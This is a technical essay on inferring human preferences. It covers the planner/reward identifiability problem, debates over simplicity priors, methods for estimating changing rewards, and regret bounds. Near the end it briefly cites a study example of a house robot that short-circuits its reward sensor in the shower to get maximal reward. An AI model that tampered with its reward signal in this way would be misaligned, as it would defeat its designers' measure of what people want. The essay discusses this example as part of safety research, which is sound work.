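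Some people therefore suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should have comparable complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that most such suggestions come from a wish to escape the theorem, not from a principled understanding of planners and rewards. They also get round the requirement by using a simple rule to divide the states into two groups, then applying the indifferent planner with zero reward in one group and the greedy planner with the policy-copying reward in the other. They concede that this may not be the simplest balanced pair, but see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler.

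When rewards can change over time, a degenerate explanation can divide the information in a record of behavior between the planner and the reward by date. Suppose someone's meals over 100 days are so irregular that the record takes 100 bits. One explanation is that on odd days she wants nothing and her planner determines the meal, while on even days she wants exactly what she eats. The planner and the reward then contain about 50 bits each. If an observer required a 30–70 split, the explanation could divide the record after day 30 instead.

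A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposed looking for a simple reward together with a planner that pursues it effectively, but added that this tends to find simple subgoals. For example, if a person saves for a motorbike at twenty and for her children's education at forty, this method might identify money as her goal at both ages.

Another commenter proposed a score with four parts. The first measures how well the planner and reward together predict what the person does. The second measures how well the reward alone predicts it, so the actions she takes should have high rewards. The last two penalise the complexity of the planner and the reward, with a heavier penalty on the reward. In the salad and burger example, all four accounts do equally well on the first part. On the second, if we add up the rewards of the meals she ate, the change of taste scores 100,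 wanting salad throughout scores 60 − 40 = 20, wanting burgers throughout scores −20, and being perverse throughout scores −100. The change of taste has to include the date of the change in the reward, where complexity is penalised more heavily, but its lead of at least 80 points will outweigh this unless the penalty is very steep. Its lead over wanting salad throughout also grows by two points with each further burger she eats.

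This score can therefore separate accounts that are equally simple, and more data can help it do so. This is possible because its second part rests on the assumption that people mostly do what they want, which is a normative assumption unrelated to description length. The same assumption gives the policy-copying reward the highest possible score, whatever the person does. If someone's meals follow no pattern, only the penalty on complicated rewards prevents the conclusion that her tastes changed each time she chose a different lunch.

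## The dispute over whether Occam's razor is enough

A simplicity prior might still favour the true pair if the degenerate pairs are only nearly as short. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that it instead disfavours the true pair. Their argument needs a second premise, Conjecture 9, which is that a reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest pair compatible with the behaviour. By "reasonable" they mean that the pair agrees with human judgements about when people act rationally. They don't define the word more exactly because doing so would nearly solve the problem, since a machine could then search for a pair that met the definition.

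### Three arguments for the conjecture

The first argument is that human bias is very detailed. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to contain the size of this effect for each product and each person, and the same for overconfidence and every other bias. From any pair, an observer can calculate the agent's regret in each state s, which is the value the agent loses there by not following the best policy:

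Reg(s) = V\*(s) − V(s).

For a reasonable pair of planner and reward, the loss at each step is a complicated function. For the degenerate pairs it is constant. The loss is zero for the indifferent planner with zero reward and for the greedy planner with the policy-copying reward, and it is exactly 1 at every step when both signs of the greedy pair are reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann think people underestimate the complexity of reasonable pairs because judging others feels easy, as do social skills, which are very hard to program.

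But a policy is also complicated, so the conjecture holds only if the facts about bias add information to it. The second argument is that they do, because judgements about bias depend on who makes them. In a 1984 study, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A reasonable pair would therefore contain information about the judge's culture and personality that is not in the behaviour of the person judged.

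The third argument is that people have looked for a simple rule for a very long time and not found one. Economists' theory of revealed preference offers the rule that people want what they choose, but taken literally, this implies that someone who fails an exam they could have passed wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the long search as a sign of difficulty, not a proof.

The NIPS reviewer who saw little new in the first theorem also criticised this step. The submitted version had a theorem that assumed that describing the policy and its biases together takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, for some constant C. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification and suspected that the 5 was there to make the proof work. The authors' response persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was plausible. The published paper replaces the theorem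 with a conjecture.

### Could the true pair be the shortest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that none of this rules out what he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair of planner and reward is the simplest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs copy the shortest program for the policy. If that program runs the intended planner on the intended reward, each degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus a little extra code, so it is slightly longer.

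This could happen with a chess engine. The shortest description of its moves in every possible position is probably the engine itself, a search procedure with the goal of winning. A planner that ignores the goal and "just plays those moves" would have to include the engine to generate them.

On this view, the detail of human bias proves little. A messy brain in a varied world produces a complicated policy, and the true pair can be complicated too without being longer than its rivals. Kokotajlo also denied that a pair must be longer just because it contains more information than the policy. Any program, even the shortest, contains more information than the behaviour it produces, because other programs could have produced the same behaviour. Physicists have also searched for a long time without finding a complete theory, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

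He gave an everyday case where simplicity does seem to work. Someone gives little to charity, gives it conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. This person may want to help the poor and have a separate excuse for each of these facts, or may want to appear charitable. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason.

Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor is not enough. One of his reasons was that a better theory of the brain may divide it into many parts, none of them clearly a planner or a reward. People would then have to argue about which parts an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

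### Laws of physics and initial conditions

Kokotajlo's main objection was that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as value learning explains behavior by combining a planner with a reward. Physics also allows degenerate explanations. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that everything which has ever happened then happens, or they could be the whole list of events, with laws that do nothing. If such explanations show that Occam's razor is not enough for inferring preferences, they should also show that it is not enough for physics.

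One commenter answered that predicting a person doesn't require the division, but helping them requires knowing their reward. An observer with a degenerate pair can predict a person perfectly, just as a physicist with a strange but accurate law can predict every event. Another commenter added that a degenerate pair would be good enough for a machine that only imitated people, but the aim is usually to help people get what they want better than they do on their own.

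Kokotajlo replied that physicists do need the division when they ask what would have happened if things had been different. He gave the example of asking whether publishing the nuclear launch codes would have led to a launch. If the law is that the actual events happen whatever the initial conditions, then publishing the codes would have been harmless.

Physicists, however, can also answer "what would happen if" questions by running an experiment and observing the result. A commenter also pointed out that a program which predicts sequences can take a description of the codes being published, along with everything else it has seen, and predict what comes next. Neither method reveals a person's reward. No one knows how to give a person a chosen reward function and observe what their planner does with it, and a prediction of their behaviour in new circumstances only describes more of their policy.

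Another commenter pointed out that a record of physical events contains many inputs and outputs of the same laws, because the laws apply to each new state of the world. A single policy, by contrast, is one output of a planner, for one reward that nobody has observed. This difference matters even more when preferences change.

### Minus signs and missing biases

Armstrong accepted that the three original degenerate pairs are easy to exclude, and said that two bits of information would be enough. But other pairs that are almost as degenerate would fit the new restriction, and excluding those would take more information. He argued that an observer who excluded them all would end up specifying the right pair by hand.

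Armstrong also pointed to the reversed pair (−p, −R), which is about as short as the true one. Kokotajlo thought that this argument, too, would discredit Occam's razor in every field, because anyone can take a good theory and insert two changes that cancel out. A search for the simplest theory finds the original first. Armstrong replied that the razor works in other fields, so the comparison only shows that value learning is different.

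Kokotajlo is right that inserting two minus signs makes a program a little longer, but a programmer can write the reversed pair without inserting them. Route planners often assign each road a cost and choose the route with the lowest total. They could instead assign each road a negative reward and choose the highest total, and neither version is a modified copy of the other. An observer who found a program in someone's head that always picked the lowest number in a table couldn't tell from its length whether the person was minimizing costs or perversely minimizing rewards.

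Most of the remaining exchange was about bias. Armstrong compared the two kinds of pair to compressed image files. One file unpacks into a picture, and the other unpacks into the same picture plus a second, very detailed one, which stands for the facts about bias. The file with two pictures has to be longer unless the second picture follows from the first. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what it should prove, because if his hypothesis is true, the facts about bias follow from the shortest program for the policy with almost no extra code. Armstrong agreed that a simple derivation might exist, but said it was evidence against one that nobody had found it.

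That evidence is fairly weak. No general method finds shortest programs, so people could easily miss a short derivation that exists. Yet its existence alone would not help an observer much. Suppose that the shortest program for someone's behaviour has 1,000 parts, one of which is her planner and another her reward. Identifying these two parts takes only about 20 bits, which hardly lengthens the description, but there are 999,000 possible choices, all consistent with the same program and behaviour.

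Steven Byrnes, commenting on a post by Armstrong, similarly guessed that a perfect model of the brain would help only if combined with a function that turns the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. In another discussion, a commenter argued that good programs consist of reusable parts, so simplicity should favour a sensible division. The reply was that the division that makes a program shortest is unlikely to separate preferences from everything else.

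The commenter who stressed prediction also doubted that the true pair would be exactly the shortest. If N pairs are about equally simple, the true pair has roughly a 1/N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo answered that the order isn't random, because many of those N pairs are the true pair with something added. This answer is good for the wrapped copies but weaker for pairs that divide the same program differently.

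The underlying disagreement is about whether people have a planner and a reward at all. Armstrong thinks the division is a stance that observers take towards someone to predict them or satisfy their preferences, not a natural fact about the world. Kokotajlo was less sure. If Armstrong is right, there may be no true planner-reward pair for the shortest program to contain.

### What changes when there is a history

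The exchange concerned a single policy. For a policy history, Kokotajlo's hypothesis would have to be that the shortest program for the whole history runs the true planner on the true reward at every step. The consequences below are not in the exchange, but they follow from the near-ties between explanations of a history.

If only the reward changes, a history is better evidence for the hypothesis than a single policy, because the same planner is applied to many rewards. Suppose that a planner with all its biases takes 10,000 bits to describe, and that each of 100 successive rewards takes 50. Describing the planner once and then the rewards takes 15,000 bits, while describing each of the 100 policies separately could take about a million. The shortest program for the history will therefore probably describe whatever the policies have in common only once.

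But the policies may share tastes as well as planning. If someone dislikes pain all her life and has a tendency to panic that comes and goes, the dislike belongs to the shared part and the tendency to panic belongs to the changing part. An observer who called the shared part the planner and the changing part the reward would misclassify both.

When the planner can change as well as the reward, the true account also has to specify whether each change was one of taste or of planning. In the example of salads and burgers, reversing either the reward or the planner switches the meal. So if the meals switch 20 times, each switch could be a change of taste or of planning, and all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations fit the observed meals.

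If the changes are unrelated, the labels can be expensive. Take a man whose habits change 20 times in his first ten years of retirement. He gives up cycling because it bores him, stops backing up his photographs because he forgets, changes his newspaper because he prefers the other one, and misses the dentist because he mixes up the dates. Call his behaviour H and the labels L. Any program that outputs the true account can easily output both, so the account can't be much shorter than K(H, L). If L has no pattern and no connection to H that a short program could use, then

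K(H, L) ≈ K(H) + 20.

An account that attributes every change to taste needs only K(H) bits plus a fixed number of extra bits. Ignoring that fixed number, a simplicity prior makes the true account about a million times less likely than this one. With 40 such changes, the factor is about a trillion. Something like Conjecture 9 follows here from a counting argument, because for any history, fewer than one in 1,024 patterns of labels can be shortened by more than ten bits.

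Kokotajlo could object that this count treats all patterns as equally plausible, although real changes have causes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticised the same assumption in older no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a woman has a baby, sleeps badly and starts planning one day ahead instead of thirty. She drops 20 habits, including saving, cooking in batches, booking trains early and watering the garden. If each change takes 10 bits to describe separately, the list takes 200 bits. A program that already contains her planner might need only 15 bits to change the planning horizon from thirty days to one. The shortest program for her behaviour then contains the common cause, and the label "planning" adds almost nothing for any of the 20 changes.

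The label is still uncertain, though. A degenerate account can contain the same short program and describe her as wanting, each day, exactly what she does. A drop in the number from thirty to one may also mean either that she lost the ability to plan for next month or that she stopped caring about it. Economists usually count such impatience as a preference.

If the reward changes have a common cause, the true account can be within a fixed number of bits of the shortest one, or be the shortest by at most a fixed number of bits. Unrelated changes can make the true account longer than the shortest by an amount that keeps growing. A longer history can therefore strengthen a simplicity prior's bias toward the wrong account without limit, while any bias toward the right one stays bounded.

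### Favouring planners that do well on random rewards

A commenter on *Reward learning summary*, a post by Armstrong, suggested a prior that depends on how well a planner works instead of how long it is. The observer gives a planner many rewards, drawn at random with simple ones more likely, and calculates the average reward that its policies collect. This average is the planner's score. The commenter called the result an evolutionary prior, on the grounds that planners which do well with whatever reward they get are more likely to exist, and thought that it would remove the no-free-lunch result. One version makes the probability of a planner proportional to

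e^(β × score),

where a larger β favours competent planners more strongly.

One test uses the single-state version of Armstrong's machine, which presses either button 0 or button 1. In this test, the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, and β is 10.

| Planner | Score | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 22,026 |
| Always-0 | 0.5 | 148 |
| Always-1 | 0.5 | 148 |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | 1 |

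As before, four pairs fit a press of button 0. Adding up their weights gives a probability of 99.3% that the machine's reward is (1, 0). If the machine draws a new planner and a new reward at each of ten steps, the observer's best guess at the whole reward history is right with probability 0.993¹⁰, or about 94%. With a uniform prior over planners, that probability was one in 1,024.

The prior also deals with reversed signs in general. If every reward is as likely as its negative, then −p scores exactly minus what p scores, because it does for each reward what p would do for the opposite one. An indifferent planner scores zero because its fixed policy does as well on some rewards as it does badly on others. If a human planner scores 0.9 on a scale where a perfect planner scores 1, then with β = 10 it is about 8,100 times as likely as an indifferent planner and 66 million times as likely as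 its own reversal. This prior therefore supplies what Armstrong said simplicity could not, but it relies on the normative assumption that β is positive. With β = −10, the same observer would be just as confident of the opposite rewards.

The policy-copying reward remains possible, however. A perfectly rational planner that receives it returns the observed policy, because that policy collects 1 at every step and any other collects less. This pair contains the best possible planner, which is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the human planner in the example. In the test with buttons 0 and 1, the winning explanation was the greedy planner with the policy-copying reward.

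A reward of zero also remains possible. Every policy is optimal for it, so a planner can return the observed policy for a reward of zero, act perfectly on every other reward, and still get the highest score. A planner can do almost as well by returning the observed policy for a reward that is unlikely to be drawn at random. If that reward has a probability of one in a million, a planner that handles only that reward badly loses at most about a millionth of its score range.

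Planners with such exceptions are complicated, so an observer could also penalise description length. The true pair and the degenerate ones then score almost equally again, with the competence prior slightly favouring perfect rationality over human planning. Armstrong said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour already tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational". In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that a superintelligent AI with all the world's video feeds and perfect predictions of human behaviour could still reach that conclusion without being wrong about anything it had observed.

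When rewards can change over time, a prior that favours competent planners also favours explaining changes in behaviour as changes in what a person wants. Suppose a man has a stroke and his planning score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. He starts leaving pans on the stove and putting his shoes on before his socks. With β = 10, the prior makes his new planner e³, or about 20, times less likely than his old one. Only the complexity of his new wants counts against the alternative account, in which he plans as well as ever but now wants the pans left on the stove. If the observer copies those wants from his behaviour, they take few bits beyond those that describe the behaviour.

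The commenter considered scoring planners either in randomly chosen worlds or in the actual world. If they are scored in the actual world, a planner's score can fall even though the planner has not changed. For example, a pedestrian who always looks right first before crossing does well in London and badly in Paris. If she moves to Paris and keeps looking right first, an observer who scores her planner by its success there will consider that planner less likely than before, and will have more reason to suspect that she no longer cares about avoiding cars.

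## Methods that estimate changing preferences

Researchers who estimate changing preferences from data usually fix the planner in advance. Many reward histories still fit the data, so they also restrict how the reward may change. Some look for the fewest changes, some expect changes to be small or to recur, and a group of economists looks for the smallest change in taste that explains what people bought.

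### The fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues look for the reward history with the fewest switches and justify this choice by Occam's razor. Their planner is an entropy-regularised agent that has a noise level of 1 and foresees how its reward will change.

Changes in reward are easy to estimate when there is only one state. Suppose a café customer chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time for 50 days and 88% of the time for the next 50. Her log-odds of choosing tea double from about 1 to about 2, so the difference between the two rewards must also double. A single change in her rewards is enough to explain her choices.

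With many states, the basic operation is to test whether one constant reward could have produced all the policies in a given stretch of time. For this to be possible, the formula that gives this agent's rewards in terms of its policies and the free values v(t, s) must hold with the same reward at every step, though v may vary. These conditions are linear equations, so a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. For 25 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, there are 6,250 equations in 1,375 unknowns.

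The search runs backwards, because the value after the last step is zero and every earlier value depends on what follows. It first finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain. If a constant reward fits steps 31 to 50, it also fits steps 35 to 50, so each test can halve the range of possible starting points. With 50 steps, finding each stretch takes about six tests. The search then treats the value at the start of this stretch as known, finds the longest stretch that ends just before it, and continues until it reaches the first step.

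Taking the longest stretch each time gives the smallest possible number of switches. Suppose the search finds the stretches 31–50 and 18–30. In any other history that fits, the last stretch must start at step 31 or later, because no constant reward explains steps 30 to 50. The stretch before it must start at step 18 or later, because otherwise it would contain all of steps 17 to 30, which no constant reward explains. So no other history can reach further back with the same number of stretches.

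This argument has one possible gap. Many rewards may fit the final stretch, and they give different values at step 31. The search might go wrong if the choice among them affected whether a constant reward could explain steps 17 to 30. Shehab and colleagues state a lemma to rule this out, but the printed proof contains a mistake. The proof compensates for a different value at the end of a stretch by changing the reward at the last step only, so the reward is no longer constant.

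The lemma is still true, and potential shaping provides a proof. If the value at the end of the stretch changes by d(s), add d(s) to every v(t, s) in the stretch and add

d(s) − γ E[d(s′)]

to the reward at every step. All the equations still hold, and the reward is still constant because the added amount is the same each time.

The minimum number of switches may be lower than the true number even when the observer knows every policy exactly. For example, the indifferent agent in the two rooms chose at random throughout, although its reward changed at steps 9, 10 and 11, so the method finds no switches.

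### How much data the search needs

An observer who has only recorded runs must estimate each action's probability from how often the agent took it. Shehab and colleagues use a standard bound on the error. After N visits to a state at a given step, the estimated probability of an action is, with confidence δ, within

ε = √[log(2/(1 − δ)) / 2N]

of the true one. The equations contain logarithms, and the error in the logarithm is at most ε/(α − ε), where α is a lower bound on the action's true probability and is larger than ε. The method accepts any reward history that fits the policies to within these margins, and again looks for the fewest switches.

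They tested it on their simulated agent in the 25-cell grid. The first reward function had random values between 0 and 1. At each of five switches, they added a random amount to every value, up to a limit that rose from 0.1 at the first switch to 0.4. They set δ to 0.9999. If 8 million runs are spread evenly over the grid, the margin for an action taken 20% of the time is about 0.02. With 200,000 runs, it is about 0.14, which is larger than the change in any single reward at the first switch. This helps explain why the method found only about one of the five switches with 200,000 runs.

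Shehab and colleagues also measured how well the inferred stretches matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random grouping scores 0 on average. The score was 0.97 with 4 million runs, 0.73 with 1 million and 0.39 with 200,000.

If every true probability lies within its margin, the true reward history is one of the candidates, so the smallest number of switches among them can't exceed the true number. But the guarantee covers one probability at a time, and the grid has 6,250 of them. Adding up the chances of failure guarantees only that there is at least a 37.5% chance that all the probabilities lie within their margins. The real chance is probably much higher, since the bound is conservative.

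### Drifting weights for home and water

A thirsty animal may want water a little less with every sip, and a model with a few abrupt switches describes such gradual change poorly. An earlier model of mice in a labyrinth, by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, uses the same kind of planner but treats the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as being at home or being at the water. The weights follow a Gaussian random walk, meaning that each weight is its previous value plus a random step drawn from a bell curve.

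A random-walk model penalizes each step in proportion to its square. If a single rise of 1 has a penalty of 1, ten steps of 0.1 have a total penalty of only 0.1, so the model favors gradual change. A method that penalizes the number of switches favors the sudden rise, because it counts that rise as one switch and the gradual rise as ten. The same sparse record can therefore look like a slow drift under the random walk and an abrupt change under the switch count. When a random-walk model infers weights that form smooth curves, some of the smoothness comes from the random-walk assumption.

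Shehab and colleagues developed a second method, which assumes that the rewards at all steps are combinations of a small number of features. It makes no assumption about how the weights change, and it infers the features as well as the weights. They arrange the rewards in a table with one column for each step. The number of features needed is the *rank* of this table, the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. In the 25-cell grid with 5 actions and 50 steps, the table has 6,250 entries, but two features and their weights can describe it with 350 numbers.

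Finding the lowest rank is hard in general, so they minimise the nuclear norm instead. This is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the table. Standard optimisation methods can minimise this sum, and doing so tends to bring many of the singular values to zero.

In the experiment, one feature rewarded the agent for being in the home cell at the top left of the grid, and the other for being in the water cell at the bottom. The weights on these features followed a random walk for 50 steps. At each step the agent could move in four directions or stay, and wind sometimes blew it into a neighbouring cell. Shehab and colleagues worked out the agent's policy and inferred the rewards from it. Their method recovered the two features, while the older drifting-weight method gave reasonable but noisier estimates. The comparison was uneven,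 because the older method can't handle large datasets and received far fewer demonstrations.

They then tested whether the inferred rewards could predict behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers between some cells and one with sticky cells, where any action left the agent in place with probability 0.8. For each inferred reward, they computed the best policy in the new grid and scored that policy on how probable it made a sample of runs by an agent with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

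| Policy used for prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best policy for the few-feature reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy from the original grid, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Best policy for the drifting-weight reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Best policy for a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The few-feature reward did nearly as well as the true one in both grids. Performance in these grids is a stricter test than reproducing the original behaviour, as the altered door in the two-room example showed. In the grid with barriers, both of the other inferred rewards did worse than copying the old policy. One of them came from the drifting-weight method, even though the true weights followed the random walk that method assumes.

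The names of the features are less certain than these scores suggest. Suppose an agent starts out wanting only home and ends up wanting only water. With the features "home" and "water", the weights go from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With the features "home" and "home or water", the weights for the same rewards go from (1, 0) to (−1, 1), as if the agent had come to dislike home. Shehab and colleagues aligned their inferred features with the true ones before comparing them, which is impossible for a real mouse because its true features are unknown.

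Ke and colleagues' model, also applied to mice, assumes that the animal switches among a few reward functions and can return to earlier ones. If a mouse alternates 20 times between seeking water and exploring, the fewest-switches method counts 20 changes and may assign different rewards to different periods of exploring. A switching model can describe the whole record with two reward functions. Shehab and colleagues point out that some earlier methods of this kind require the analyst to know the number of reward functions in advance.

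### The smallest change in taste

Economists often assume that consumers plan without noise, always buying the best bundle of goods they can afford. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) made this assumption in *Prices versus preferences* to study why British people bought less tobacco between 1980 and 2000. The price of tobacco rose faster than other prices, and people learned more about its harms.

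They assume that a consumer's utility at time t is

B(q) + α_t x,

where q is the whole bundle, x is the amount of tobacco in it, and B is a base utility that never changes. Only the number α_t varies, raising or lowering the value of every unit of tobacco by the same amount.

Suppose a shopper spends £20 on 4 packets of tobacco and 16 units of other goods when everything costs £1. Later tobacco costs £2, other goods still cost £1, and she spends £26 on 7 packets and 12 other units. The later bundle would have cost £19 on the first occasion, and the earlier one would have cost £24 on the second, so each time she turned down a cheaper bundle that she chose on the other occasion. If we assume she maximizes a utility function that always increases with the amounts bought, no fixed function can explain both choices, so her tastes must have changed.

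Adams and colleagues' first theorem gives the general test. A set of purchases fits their model exactly when there are numbers B_t, α_t and μ_t, with μ_t positive, such that for every two dates s and t

B_s − B_t + α_t(x_s − x_t) ≤ μ_t(C_t(q_s) − C_t(q_t))

and α_t is at most μ_t times the price of tobacco. Here C_t(q) is the cost of a bundle at date t's prices, and μ_t is the utility of an extra pound. The first inequality holds because a consumer with diminishing returns gains no more from a different bundle than its extra cost would suggest. The second ensures that the base utility never falls when the consumer gets more tobacco.

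If every α_t is zero, this becomes an older test of stable preferences by the economist Sydney Afriat, which data can fail. Their second theorem is that any set of prices and purchases passes the new test if no two dates have the same amount of tobacco. So the model fits almost anything, even with the planner fixed and only one number free to change at each date. If some dates do have the same amount of tobacco, the data still pass the new test if the purchases of other goods on those dates pass Afriat's test among themselves.

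The proof replaces the price of tobacco with a *virtual price*, the price at which someone with the unchanged base utility would have bought the same bundle. It equals the actual price minus α_t/μ_t. If the virtual prices are high enough, the cost of any bundle depends almost entirely on how much tobacco it contains. Each bundle then costs more than every bundle with less tobacco, so the ranking implied by the choices depends only on the amount of tobacco and is always consistent.

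### Choosing one of the taste histories that fit

The theorem puts no upper limit on the size of the taste change, so Adams and colleagues look for the smallest one. They set α to zero at a reference date, fix the scale of utility there, and minimise the sum of the squares of the other α_t. They report the results mainly as α_t/μ_t, the change in what the consumer would pay for a little more tobacco, and describe these amounts as minimal too.

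But the smallest α_t need not give the smallest change in willingness to pay. For the shopper, set μ to 1 at the first date. The inequalities then require

3α₂ ≥ 1 + 2μ₂ and α₂ ≤ 2μ₂.

The smallest possible α₂ is 1/2, with μ₂ = 1/4, so her willingness to pay rises by £2 a packet, but with a large μ₂, a rise of just over 67p would also fit. The procedure lets the utility of money vary, and in this example it produces the largest change in willingness to pay that the model allows.

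Adams (2013) includes an earlier version of the study in the doctoral thesis *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, and explains there that directly minimising changes in willingness to pay would be much harder to compute. Adams also concludes that, without further assumptions, nobody can separate the effect of prices from that of a change in taste for a single good.

### British smokers, 1980 to 2000

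Adams and colleagues used data from the Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 randomly selected households a year. They used every second year of the survey and included people who were 25 to 35 in 1980. They compared those who had left school by age 15 with those who had stayed longer. Within each group, they studied light, moderate and heavy smokers, defined as the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of tobacco's share of spending.

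The survey questioned different households each year, so to follow a "moderate smoker" over time, the researchers had to assume that neither prices nor changing tastes altered people's ranking by tobacco spending within their education group. They also estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money to afford its previous purchases. Otherwise, rising incomes would have made later budgets so much larger than earlier ones that few purchases could have conflicted with stable tastes.

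On these estimates, tobacco's share of moderate smokers' spending fell from 8.3% to 6.7% in the less educated group and from 3.6% to 0.6% in the more educated group. Adams and colleagues conclude that the rise in price alone can't explain the purchases of any of the six groups. They do not say what percentage of the decline was due to price rather than taste.

The test is also less sensitive to falling demand than this conclusion suggests. The main analysis has only two kinds of goods, tobacco and other non-durables. Measure prices so that other goods always cost 1, and let the price of tobacco go from p to p′. If purchases change by Δx for tobacco and Δy for other goods, each bundle was affordable when the consumer chose the other only if

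pΔx + Δy ≤ 0 and p′Δx + Δy ≥ 0.

Subtracting the first from the second gives (p′ − p)Δx ≥ 0. Choices can therefore conflict with stable tastes only if tobacco purchases and the relative price of tobacco move in the same direction, as they did for the shopper. If someone smokes steadily less while the price steadily rises, the test can't detect even a large change of taste.

The evidence against stable tastes must therefore come from interruptions in the decline or from comparisons between groups. In Adams's version of the data, which divides the education groups slightly differently, estimated purchases by less educated heavy smokers rose from 5.75 to 6.37 units between 1984 and 1986, while tobacco became relatively more expensive. Comparisons between groups matter because Adams and colleagues require all six groups to share the same base utility. If one group buys more tobacco at a higher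 price than another buys at a lower one, the model may fit the data only if the groups' tastes differ.

Willingness to pay fell further among more educated people. The 95% confidence intervals of the two education groups did not overlap for light and moderate smokers, but they did for heavy smokers. The thesis reports willingness to pay relative to that of a less educated heavy smoker in 1980. In 2000, moderate smokers' willingness to pay was 5.5 units of the price index below that level in the less educated group and 10.3 below it in the more educated group.

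Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for people who spent more and less than the median share on alcohol. The paper's results section reports that education made a significant difference only for moderate smokers who drank little, but its conclusion reports a significant difference for every group except heavy smokers who drank a lot.

The education gap also depends on assumptions about the utility of money. More educated people spent more overall, and people tended to buy less tobacco as their total spending rose. Adams found no significant difference in α_t itself between the education groups, so a difference in the utility of money could account for part of the gap in willingness to pay. The gap in α_t became significant in an alternative model, which assumes that people plan their spending over a lifetime so that an extra pound, adjusted for interest, is worth the same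 to them every year.

### If the planner had changed

These methods can give the wrong answer when their assumption about the planner is wrong. Suppose the café customer's preference for tea never changed, but on day 51 she began to pay more attention and her noise halved. Her log-odds still go from 1 to 2, so every method that assumes a constant noise level of 1 infers that her reward changed.

| Method | Change it would infer |
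|---|---|
| Fewest switches | One switch on day 51, when her preference for tea doubles |
| Few shared features | The same single feature throughout, with its weight doubling on day 51 |
| Drifting weights | A gradual rise in the weight of tea around day 51 |
| Switching rewards | Two reward functions, the second with twice the preference for tea |

All of these answers fit the data reasonably well. With many states, too, one change in noise produces at most one apparent switch in reward. Dividing the reward and the values by the noise level gives an agent with a noise level of 1, one constant reward before the change, and another after it. Potential shaping can then correct any mismatch in value at the change.

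If her planner had instead become perverse on day 51, so that she usually picked the drink she liked less, the first method would infer that she now preferred coffee. If she had become slightly more careful every day, the first method would need a new reward each day, or 99 switches in 100 days. An analyst might take that many switches as a sign that something other than her tastes was changing. The drifting-weight method would give no such sign, because it assumes small daily changes.

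Adams and colleagues' model assumes that choices contain no random error, but consumers can make other kinds of mistakes. Suppose the shopper's tastes never changed and she bought 7 packets because she hadn't noticed that the price had gone up from £1 to £2. She then chose as she would have if tobacco still cost £1. The model represents this as a virtual price of £1, the same virtual price it would give an attentive shopper who had come to value each packet £1 more.

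## What a wrong explanation costs

The shopper who bought 7 packets of tobacco may have come to value tobacco more, or she may have missed the rise in price. Someone shopping for her has to act on one of these explanations or hedge between them. If she missed the rise, buying 7 packets for her repeats her mistake.

The cost of such an error is the helper's regret. If π is now the helper's policy and R is the person's true reward, the regret is

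Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the total reward the helper can expect to bring about and V\*(R) is the most that any policy could.

### Half of the worst case

Armstrong and Mindermann take a lower bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). In one of that paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether that reading is false or whether the shower really is best and the low reading for baking cakes is false. In value learning, the person's behaviour takes the place of the sensor reading.

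For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. To prove this, let R be the reward for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart in value, and let M and m be those values. If the helper's policy is worth v under R, its regret is M − v. Under −R every value changes sign, so the best policy is worth −m, the helper's is worth −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them must be at least half of that. Observed behaviour doesn't determine which of the two rewards is the true one, because (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R).

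A helper can limit its worst-case expected regret to half the maximum only by hedging. Suppose it cooks either salad or burgers for someone each day for 100 days, and the meal she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. If it always cooks salad, its regret is 0 if she always wants salad and 200 if she always wants burgers. If it tosses a coin every day, its expected regret is 100 in both cases. A helper that does as well as possible by one reward does as badly as possible by the reverse of that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal in their introduction, which is right for a helper that commits to one explanation, although the bound gives only half the maximum.

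### A known past and an unknown future

If the state includes the date, a reward history is a single reward function, so the bound applies unchanged. The argument also works from any date onward. Suppose the helper knows exactly what the diner wanted on each of the first 60 days. Reversing her rewards on the last 40 days would not contradict that knowledge. The largest possible regret over those 40 days is 80, and any plan the helper makes has a regret of at least 40 in some possible future.

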